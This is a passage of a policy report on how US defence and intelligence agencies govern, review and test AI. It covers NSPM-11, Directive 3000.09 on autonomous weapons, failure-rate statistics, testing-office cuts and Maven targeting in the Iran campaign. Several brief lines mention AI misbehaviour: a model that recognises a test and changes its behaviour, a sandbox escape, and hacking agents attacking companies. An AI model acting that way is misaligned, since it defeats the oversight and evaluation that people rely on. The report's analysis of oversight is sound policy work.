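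NSPM-12 may at least make failures more visible. It required the NSA to recommend new incident-reporting standards by 11 August. The committee then has 60 days to adopt them, and agencies have another 60 to change their own policies, which makes the final deadline 9 December 2026 at the latest. Agencies must also inventory their national security systems each year, but they need only list the computer systems, not the AI in them or how anyone uses it.

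The table below lists the main offices and their powers. It leaves out agency heads and commanders, who can generally withdraw a system from their own organisations.

| Office | Duty in AI assurance | Main legal basis | Power to stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office | Coordinates AI policy and adoption, and runs the Responsible AI programme | Section 238 of the fiscal 2019 defence act and a 2021 Pentagon memo | No general veto apparent |
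| Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Oversees realistic trials of major weapons programmes | Sections 139 and 4171 of Title 10, US Code | Indirect: full production must wait for the director's report |
| Director of National Intelligence | Co-writes the risk strategy and test methods | NSPM-11 | No new veto in NSPM-11; has a seat on the committee |
| NSA, including its AI Security Center | Co-writes the same documents and works with companies to secure their models | NSPM-11 and NSPM-12 | Emergency directives on information security |
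| Committee on National Security Systems | Co-writes the policy on AI use and sets security requirements | NSPM-11 and NSPM-12 | Binding directives on information security |
| Office of Management and Budget | Co-writes the policy on AI use and checks civilian agencies' compliance with system security rules | NSPM-11 and NSPM-12 | None stated; has a seat on the committee |
| CAISI | Tests commercial models with developers' cooperation | Commerce Department authority | None |
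| White House science, security and cyber advisers | Review the risk strategy, and some also review the test methods | NSPM-11 | None stated, though a slow review could delay publication |

The test director's authority covers major weapons programmes, so it does not extend to a subscription to a commercial chatbot. NSPM-11 assigns no task to CAISI, and President Trump did not address it to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Executive Order 14409 separately gives the government early access to some commercial models, but participation is voluntary. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order bars any interpretation that would make it a licensing or clearance requirement.

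### The Pentagon's AI office

The standing of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which might seem the natural office to handle AI assurance, has been uncertain for years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, a 2021 memo placed the office directly under the deputy secretary to give it more authority. Three years later, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the directives defining the CDAO's role were still drafts and that other parts of the department were unclear about its responsibilities.

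In 2025 the Pentagon moved the office under its research and engineering chief. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that some analysts feared the move would sideline AI work, while Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, argued that it helped the office deliver AI faster. Both could be right if adoption speeds up while assurance gets less attention. Adoption is a large part of the office's job. Stanley (2026) told a House Armed Services subcommittee in May that the January strategy sets out how the office will integrate AI into warfighting, intelligence and administration.

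The office has struggled to staff its assurance work. By February 2026, it had filled only three of its ten Responsible AI posts, according to a GAO report covered in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A working council meant to coordinate this work across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI.

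The lapse had practical effects. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which covers the same audit, says the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from a 2022 plan and the Air Force struggled to learn about other components' practices while setting up its own governance. The council still has no charter defining its roles and responsibilities. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, but even a fully staffed council would only coordinate, with no evident power to block a system.

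### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress has assigned a more senior group to consider future systems. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the defence secretary to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the chief digital and AI officer, and the secretary can add others. The law does not name the director of operational testing as a member, although much of the committee's work concerns evaluation.

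The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists today. This includes artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The committee must also forecast how such systems might develop, study what adversaries are doing, and prepare a strategy for the Pentagon's use of them. For that strategy, it must assess whether commanders could maintain oversight and whether people could override the AI "through technical, policy, or other operational controls".

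That comes close to NSPM-11's definition of controllability, and is more specific about the means. But the committee only has to assess the ability to override a system, and cannot refuse a system that lacks it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count the committee among the most notable of the act's nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of which aim to speed up adoption.

The law requires a meeting at least every three months, so a committee established on time should have met at least twice by October. There appears to be no public report that it has met. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't, since senior Pentagon officials often meet without announcing it. Better evidence will come on 31 January 2027, when the deputy secretary must send Congress a report and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027, so Congress will have less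 than a year after receiving the report to decide whether to extend the mandate.

### Overlaps, and the missing certificate

Several offices can claim authority to set the rules for testing AI. NSPM-11 assigns the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence to produce standard methods. The Pentagon's AI office has its own guidance, and the operational test director oversees trials of major weapons. Sections 1533 and 6603 of the fiscal 2026 defence act add duties for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. An Air Force unit buying a planning model might have to work out which of these rules apply, and the council that could help it has no charter.

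It has also become less clear who at the White House is responsible for reviewing AI. In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and including the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The name follows a September order directing agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the group will carry out an accord with six AI developers, and that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

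DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that Clayton would also lead broader discussions of technology and economic policy. Clayton must help write the risk strategy and test methods, and White House advisers review both documents. The named reviewers have not changed, but they may find it harder to send back the work of a colleague with a leading role in the White House.

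No published American rule requires an office to certify that AI systems in general are controllable before agencies use them. Under NSPM-11, agencies must assure that a system is *designed* to be controllable, but a supplier's description might be enough to satisfy that requirement. Its list of properties to test includes confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, but not controllability, robustness or steerability. An official must normally authorise a federal computer system before it operates, but that decision is mainly about security and privacy. An agency could therefore use an AI agent for logistics or intelligence without anyone outside the agency checking that staff could notice and correct the agent's mistakes.

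Giving one office this job has drawbacks. The agency knows its mission best, and a central office could easily become a bottleneck when the Pentagon wants new models in service within 30 days. But an agency eager to use a model has an incentive to pass it. As a compromise, the Biden framework kept the decision inside the agency but called, where practicable, for a reviewer who had not helped to build the system. Restoring that requirement for systems that can act on their own would probably add little delay compared with a central licence. At present, the closest thing to a certificate is the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for some autonomous weapons, before development and again before fielding.

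## How autonomous weapons are reviewed before they are built and fielded

Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. It allows such weapons, but three senior officials must approve most of them before full development begins and again before troops receive them. NSPM-11 ordered a rewrite by 3 September 2026, but no new version appears to have been published by early December.

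### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still find and track possible targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact.

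A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general type of target, such as every tank of a certain model. A missile sent against three tanks that a drone pilot has just spotted is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to destroy any tank it finds in a valley is autonomous. If an operator can watch the second missile and call off its attack, the directive classes it as an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon.

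Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on its intended use as well as its technical ability. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company. Anduril has marketed the drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still decides whether to attack, which makes them semi-autonomous in practice.

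The directive does not cover some systems, including mines, unarmed vehicles and cyber tools. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. A military version of the hacking agents that attacked outside companies in summer 2026 would therefore not go through this review.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which probably leaves out much of the software that suggests targets to people. During the war with Iran, a missile strike on a school killed 175 people, mostly young girls. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), the technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed outdated information in the Maven targeting system and the people who had failed to update it. A review of the missile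 would not have found outdated information in Maven.

### The missing "human in the loop"

The directive requires that weapons let the people in charge of them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not define this standard, and Just Security notes that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the circumstances. Contrary to a common belief, the directive does not require a human "in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each attack, and the phrase does not appear in it.

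A commander might exercise that judgement by choosing an area, a time limit and a type of target, then launching a weapon that selects and attacks targets within those limits on its own. If a person had to approve every attack, no weapon would meet the directive's definition of autonomous, and the senior officials would have none to review.

A Pentagon official added to the confusion by telling NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may accurately describe current practice, but the directive would allow the Pentagon to field a weapon that attacks without an operator's permission, provided the three officials had approved the weapon.

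### One munition, seven designs

A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose the Army wants one that can search for half an hour, using a camera and a neural network trained to recognise armoured vehicles. Fairly small changes to the design or the mission determine whether it needs senior review:

| Version of the munition | Category | Senior review |
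|---|---|---|
| Operator picks one vehicle on a screen, and the munition follows it even if the radio link fails | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Operator assigns a particular tank formation, and the munition chooses among its tanks | Semi-autonomous | No, but unclear if the formation scatters |
| Munition searches an area and asks the operator before each attack | Semi-autonomous | No, unless it also has a mode for attacking without asking |
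| Munition searches an area and attacks any tank it recognises | Autonomous | Yes |
| As above, but an operator watches and can call off the attack | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Munition protects a staffed base by intercepting a mass drone attack, with an operator able to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Munition carries a jammer instead of a warhead and disrupts enemy radars by itself | Autonomous | No |

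The Army must still put a munition through the review if an operator can call off its attacks, but not if it needs an operator's permission before each attack. A programme office can therefore easily avoid two rounds of senior approval by requiring that permission, and most people would probably welcome the requirement. However, the munition cannot receive permission while the enemy is jamming its radio. Just Security describes a Russian loitering munition, the V2U, that can reportedly find and attack targets without a radio link. An army that expects heavy jamming has a strong reason to want a weapon with the same ability.

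The exemption for defending a base covers only attacks that are time-critical or involve too many threats for people to handle one by one. The weapon must target objects, not people, and an operator must be able to intervene. Similar exemptions cover the defence of crewed ships and vehicles, and of uncrewed ones on operations, presumably because an incoming missile leaves very little time to get permission.

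A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably be exempt from the senior review, even though Patriots shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. The directive's other requirements, including realistic testing, would still apply, but the people who approved the system would not have to answer the three officials' questions about it.

The Army would have to document its reasons for claiming an exemption, before development and again before fielding. If it were unsure, it could ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a panel of Pentagon staff that supports the reviewers. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it was unclear who decides whether a weapon needs review. The 2023 text has a flow chart for making that decision but does not require an outside office to check the result.

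### What the reviewers must see

Suppose the Army chooses the version that attacks any tank it recognises. Before formal development, the Army needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before fielding the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

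The first review mostly covers the design and test plans. The Army must show that the munition is designed to finish its attack within the area and time its commander intended, and to stop or get further input if it cannot. Its target selection must account for the risk to anything else in the area, such as a farmer's tractor. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review.

Before the second review, testers must have assessed the munition in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it, perhaps with decoys. The Army must have trained operators and given them a display that shows what the munition is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. The Army also needs a final legal review and a way to monitor changes in the surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

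The tests must also have shown that engineers can promptly correct unintended behaviour by reprogramming the munition. This ability is close to what NSPM-11 calls controllability.

Retraining a network to fix one mistake may introduce another, so the directive calls for more testing after changes. If the new algorithm, targets or surroundings differ "substantially" from what the officials approved, the weapon needs both reviews again. The directive gives no measure of "substantially", so a team that updates its software every week would have to make that judgement each time. If the team reads the word too loosely, the weapon could become very different from the approved version, but more frequent reviews could leave troops waiting for a repair.

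The directive also sets no numerical pass mark. It requires "sufficient confidence" and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. For example, if the munition made no wrong attack in 60 independent trials, its true error rate could still be almost 5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The research chief oversees work on minimum standards for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none, so the three officials would have to decide whether such a test result was good enough.

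The reviewers also have other goals. The current research chief, Emil Michael, thinks the Pentagon has deployed too little AI. The director of operational testing is represented on the working group but has no vote in the review. Still, all three reviewers must approve a weapon, so any one of them can block it.

### The waiver for urgent need

Any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The separate requirements for testing and human judgement still apply. The directive does not define "urgent", limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review once the emergency is over, so a waiver could become permanent without anyone deciding to make it so.

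The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the review to Congress. Lawmakers should therefore know when a weapon has skipped the review, although the public may not.

The Barrier Removal Board may be another way to bypass the process, because Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not statute. If the board's power extends to weapons, it could presumably waive the testing rules as well.

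### Fourteen years without a known case

There appears to be no public record of any weapon completing the senior review. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, cited by Human Rights Watch, found that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether that had changed, because the official could not comment on individual weapons.

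Perhaps no weapon has needed the review, because the Pentagon has mostly relied on weapons whose targets a person selects, and many of its automatic defences are exempt. It could also have reviewed weapons in secret. Just Security found no reports of the United States deploying a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no direct Pentagon statement that it has not. If no weapon has gone through the review, nobody knows whether the officials would reject one their own department wanted.

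Reviewers may soon have more weapons to review. In November 2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) suggested that the Pentagon's Replicator drone programme could bring forward decisions on lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together its scattered drone programmes. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command should be able to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and its mission is to build uncrewed weapons quickly and cheaply.

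### The overdue rewrite

The Pentagon has not published a rewrite of the directive, so it is unclear whether it met the September deadline. It made the 2023 version public, but it could have kept a new one internal or still be working on it. Vincent does not mention a revised directive in a 2 December account of the new command's deadlines.

The 2023 revision shows that a new version may change little. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense, mainly because the Pentagon added ethical principles, the flow chart and the working group. The Pentagon's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core of the policy as unchanged. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also thought the revision clarified the policy more than it changed it.

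This time the order came with an instruction to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what changes the Pentagon was considering, and told NOTUS that the Pentagon might change the policy without thinking through the consequences. Horowitz was less worried, and trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. That trust has some basis, since soldiers do not want weapons that might attack their own side. But the Patriot crews in 2003 had the same reason to want a reliable system, and Patriots still shot down friendly aircraft.

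### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put the review into law. Its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would also require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control if something fails. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how weapons select targets, and a central file of failures and near misses. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the text largely follows a bill from senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and also draws on one from Democratic Senator Mark Kelly.

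Kelly's amendment would require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported that it would write Directive 3000.09 into law and effectively override Trump's order by keeping people involved in decisions to kill. That probably overstates the amendment's effect, because the directive already permits weapons that choose their own targets, and putting it into law would not require a person to approve each attack. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the bill, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and Trump's conduct of the war with Iran.

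Putting the review into law would still matter, because then neither the Barrier Removal Board nor a later rewrite of the directive could remove it. The safeguards might be weaker than they sound. A similar bill before the U.S. Congress in 2026 required supervision and fail-safe controls only "to the maximum extent practicable", and some of them only where they suited the system's design. A programme office could argue that a munition built to work under jamming cannot practicably allow supervision.

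The Senate text would also make the director of operational testing responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions. Liang notes that the administration had proposed cutting the director's budget by two-thirds.

The House committee told the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but left most of the details to the department. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw both bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

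On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released the 4,110-page final text of the FY2027 defence authorization bill. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, described it as a House-Senate agreement but reported that the chambers still seemed to disagree on how to pass it, because the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on autonomy in uncrewed surface vessels and on autonomous defences against small drones. Congress had not passed the bill by that date, so neither the Senate framework nor Kelly's amendment was law. The June drafts are also a poor guide to the final wording, since negotiators often drop or rewrite provisions that only one chamber wanted.

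### New definitions or old ones

Supporters can point out that the present definitions do not depend on any particular technology, so they apply equally to a drone with a neural network and to the Israeli Harpy, which could find and destroy radars by itself in the 1990s. Horowitz told NOTUS that the Pentagon wrote the 2023 text to be adaptable. Lawmakers also seem fairly comfortable with its vocabulary, since one 2026 bill before the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same words. New terms could also create unintended loopholes.

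Just Security favours keeping the framework but tightening its terms, especially "specific target group". In its example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one. At 40 kilometres an hour, a tank could by then be anywhere in a circle of about 560 square kilometres. A swarm searching an area that size for tanks does much the same as the autonomous munition in the table, but its makers could claim that it needs no senior review.

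The Pentagon could fix this by limiting how old a sighting may be, or how far a weapon may search from it. Any fixed limit would be somewhat arbitrary, since ships and tanks move at different speeds. But unlike the present wording, it would give programme offices a rule they could test a design against.

AI agents that plan attacks across many weapons are harder to classify as semi-autonomous or autonomous. Suppose an agent picks 30 targets and sends one munition to each. Each munition attacks only the target it received, so it may look semi-autonomous when examined separately. But no person has selected the targets, so the system as a whole is autonomous in the ordinary sense. The Pentagon could treat the agent and the munitions as one weapon system under the existing directive, but it is unclear whether it must.

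A rewrite that made this explicit would bring more systems under review, which is hard to reconcile with an order to remove barriers. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. That is a good argument against writing detailed technical categories into law, but a much weaker one against requiring a person to choose targets or a senior official to approve a weapon that chooses its own.

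## How defence and intelligence agencies test AI before use

The officials who review an autonomous weapon rely on evidence from testers. Software that suggests targets or plans supply runs does not go through that review, so testing may be the only formal check on whether it works before troops start using it. The Pentagon tests in stages, starting with written requirements and ending with monitoring in service. This approach suits equipment that stays the same for years better than a machine-learning model that its supplier replaces every few months.

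### From requirement to service

Before the Army tests, say, a neural network that marks armoured vehicles in drone video for an analyst to check, it writes requirements, such as the share of vehicles the network must find and how many false alarms it may raise. Testers can measure whether the network finds 95 percent of vehicles in desert and woodland, but a requirement to be "reliable" gives them nothing to measure. CNAS (2025) therefore urged Pentagon policy offices to work with engineers to turn the department's AI principles into measures that testers can assess. If the requirements omit vehicles half hidden in a town, testers may never check whether the network can find them.

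Programme staff then write a test plan, following the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024). For a learned system, the most important part of the plan is probably the data. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, calls for four separate sets. Developers train the network on one set and use another to adjust its settings. Developers and testers share a third set to measure the finished network. Developers never see the fourth, which must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. If they know the test examples, they can tune the network to them, even unintentionally, and a high score then shows little about how it will perform on new footage.

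In developmental testing, engineers check whether the system meets its specification. They can run the network on thousands of recorded clips overnight, so this stage is good for measuring average accuracy and finding common errors, but it can't show how the network handles situations that nobody recorded. According to the manual, training twice on the same data can also produce two different networks, so a good result for one may not hold for its replacement.

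In operational testing, an armed service's test agency tries the complete system in realistic conditions. Testers may find that analysts have stopped checking the network's marks, or that the network became less accurate when engineers compressed it to fit a small field computer. Laboratory accuracy scores would show neither problem. But live trials are slow and expensive, so testers can rarely run enough of them to find uncommon failures.

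An acquisition official then decides whether to field the system, which also needs a security authorisation before it can run on a government network. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) say a single authorisation takes 12 to 18 months. They want the Pentagon to grant provisional security approvals much faster, but to keep a separate, compulsory test of whether the model works.

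Monitoring in service is the only stage that shows how the network performs against a real enemy, but it finds failures only after they happen, and only if somebody notices them. Analysts will see the network's false alarms because they look at every mark, but someone also has to watch a sample of the unmarked footage to find the tanks the network missed.

AI systems need to be tested again after each update. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, predicted updates in "hours and days, not months and years". He doubted that troops could send every new version to a central test facility during a war, and suggested testing at unit level. A unit would have the most recent footage of the enemy, but it would probably have few people trained to test software and be eager to start using the update.

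The AI manual has a much larger gap, because it does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. The Pentagon planned to extend it once test methods for these had matured. As issued, it covers the vehicle-marking network but not the chatbots and planning agents that the January 2026 strategy aims to put into service within 30 days of release. Chatbots and planning agents are also harder to test. Testers can compare each mark on a video with the correct answer, but a language model may have to do tasks as different as summarising reports and ranking targets, which often have no single correct answer.

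Browne and Bailey (2025), of the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, argue that the Pentagon's usual technology readiness assessments miss factors specific to AI, and they propose a separate readiness scale for it. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* identifies poor evaluation as the core problem in the department's rapid adoption of AI.

### What a clean test record proves

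Testers who see no failures can calculate how high the true failure rate might still be. If trials are independent and the system fails each one with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

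To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the number to about 4,700:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Clean trials per day to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 1,000 |

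A computer can easily process 1,000 recorded clips a day, but no test range could stage that many realistic encounters with real vehicles, crews and analysts. Testers can simulate the encounters, but the failure rate they measure in simulation may differ from the rate in real use.

The bound also depends on the trials being independent. If 3,000 clips come from only 30 flights, clips from the same flight may share light, terrain and camera. In the extreme case, where all the clips from a flight succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect run only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

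Even with independent trials, the bound applies only to the mix of conditions the testers sampled. Suppose the network fails once in 1,000 attempts in clear air but once in 20 in dust, and the Army tested it only in clear air. If a tenth of its missions take place in dust, it will fail nearly 6 times in 1,000 overall.

An enemy can do more damage than bad weather because it can look for the network's weak points. For example, a paint pattern that always fools the network might appear on only one vehicle in 10,000. Testers who run 3,000 random trials would have a 74 percent chance of never seeing it, but an enemy that discovered it could paint it on every tank.

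If a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, the trials measure only how it behaves under test. Running more of them makes that measurement more precise but does not show how the model will behave in use. Strictly speaking, the bound from the trials also covers only the version tested, so testers have to start again after an update.

Engineers have other evidence, including the record of earlier versions. They can also reduce the number of trials by testing people and software separately. If testers show that the network errs less than once in 1,000 attempts, and that analysts miss fewer than 1 in 10 of its errors, the combined rate is below 1 in 10,000. Showing this takes about 3,000 trials of the network and 30 planted errors that the analysts all catch, instead of 30,000 trials of the whole system, though it gives somewhat less than 95 percent confidence in the result. The method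 works only if analysts are as alert in the field as they were in the test and the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their software, so they would probably have been less alert in the field than in a test.

### The cuts at the operational test office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees trials of major weapons, issued the AI manual, so it would presumably be responsible for extending the manual to generative models.

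On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 45 staff, made up of 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. It had 94 before the order, 82 civilians and 12 military personnel, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), gave the Pentagon seven days to issue redundancy notices and end all contractor support. It also put the office's senior executives on leave immediately and appointed a Navy test official as acting director.

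Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that this work slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, or about $6 million for each of the 49 lost posts. Salaries can account for only a small part of that, so most of the saving would have to come from contractors and other spending.

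Critics replied that weak oversight would cost more than it saved. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that a smaller office can oversee less, and that faulty weapons would waste more money and endanger troops. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an immediate reversal of the cuts. In October 2025 she and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, told Hegseth that the cuts put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). On AI, an article in War on the Rocks (2025) warned that cutting human testers before automated tools are reliable could leave the armed forces with neither enough testers nor reliable tools.

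Hegseth is right that the services have their own test teams, so testing continued after the order, but the order made it harder for people outside a service to challenge that service's results. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models. Congress has protected some of the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that the Pentagon must give Congress a certification before eliminating certain teams that attack the Pentagon's own systems during operational tests.

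### New assessment rules in the fiscal 2026 act

Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to build a common way of assessing AI. The text of the law, in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation, sets up an assessment team under the chief digital and AI officer. The team must write a standard framework with performance standards, test procedures and time limits for validating models. The framework must also let the Pentagon use assessments by other agencies, which could include CAISI's tests of commercial models. These are the deadlines:

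| Date | What the Pentagon must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the assessment team |
| 1 January 2027 | Chosen organisations to lead on particular uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Finished the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessed all major AI systems |

A system counts as major if it has at least 500 Pentagon users a year, supports military operations or the department's own functions, and is tied to a computer system whose compromise would do serious harm. A targeting tool with 200 users would be exempt from the compulsory assessment, however dangerous its mistakes. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. They also point out that Congress set no performance thresholds and left terms such as "ultimate use case-based risk" undefined. The law does not specify what happens to a system that performs badly. Nor does it name the operational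 test director as a member of the team, although Hegseth can add others.

Section 1534 required the Pentagon to create a task force by 1 April 2026 to promote AI "sandboxes", which are isolated computing environments where people can try out models without affecting live systems. The Pentagon also had to brief Congress on the task force's goals by 1 August. Sandboxes would make it safer to give an AI agent a task and see what it does, if the isolation is more effective than OpenAI's was in July. But Congress intended them as much for training and familiarisation as for testing, and Basumallik and colleagues note that the section has little on how a model would move from a sandbox into real operations.

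In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the Pentagon had missed the deadlines and set up neither the assessment team nor the task force. The law requires briefings to Congress but no public announcement, so outsiders could have overlooked a team that existed. Still, a delay would not be surprising. The Responsible AI staff would probably do much of the work, and after they began drafting clearer test processes in the spring, their office lost people to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order.

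A separate provision, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, covers the intelligence agencies. Their chief AI officer, or another official chosen by the Director of National Intelligence, must set standards for testing models in proportion to risk, including benchmarks for common tasks such as translation and object recognition. The chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test a model before buying it. The director must apply the agencies' AI policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that the agencies run on classified systems.

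Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) explains that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan also told the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the standards bodies in the Commerce Department to issue an intelligence community standard on AI assurance. A single standard could satisfy both the plan and section 6603, and could also supply the test methods that NSPM-11 required by 3 October 2026. But section 6603 sets no deadline and does not require publication, so outsiders have little means of judging progress. Its long list of qualities to test includes safety, fairness and trustworthiness, but not robustness or controllability.

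Apollo proposes that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies write acceptable failure rates into their test plans before testing starts. This would help with any model, because officials who set the acceptable rate after seeing the results can easily choose one the model has already met.

### Operation Epic Fury

The armed forces used AI in a major war before these rules were in place. During Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the data company Palantir. Kane and Chaudhry write that it generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

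Kane, a former adviser to Congress and federal departments, and Chaudhry, of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, largely support faster adoption. They think the Pentagon was right to remove many of its old barriers, but criticise it for not building up its ability to evaluate AI at the same time. In May the department expanded its list of approved AI suppliers for its most secret networks from one to eight. If each supplier released a new model every three months, testers would have 32 to evaluate each year, or about one every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry believe the Pentagon relies heavily on the suppliers' own benchmarks.

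The most recent public accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that the system identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures don't measure how often strikes on Iran hit the wrong target, because they predate the campaign and because people are supposed to confirm each target, estimate the harm to civilians and get legal advice before a commander approves a strike.

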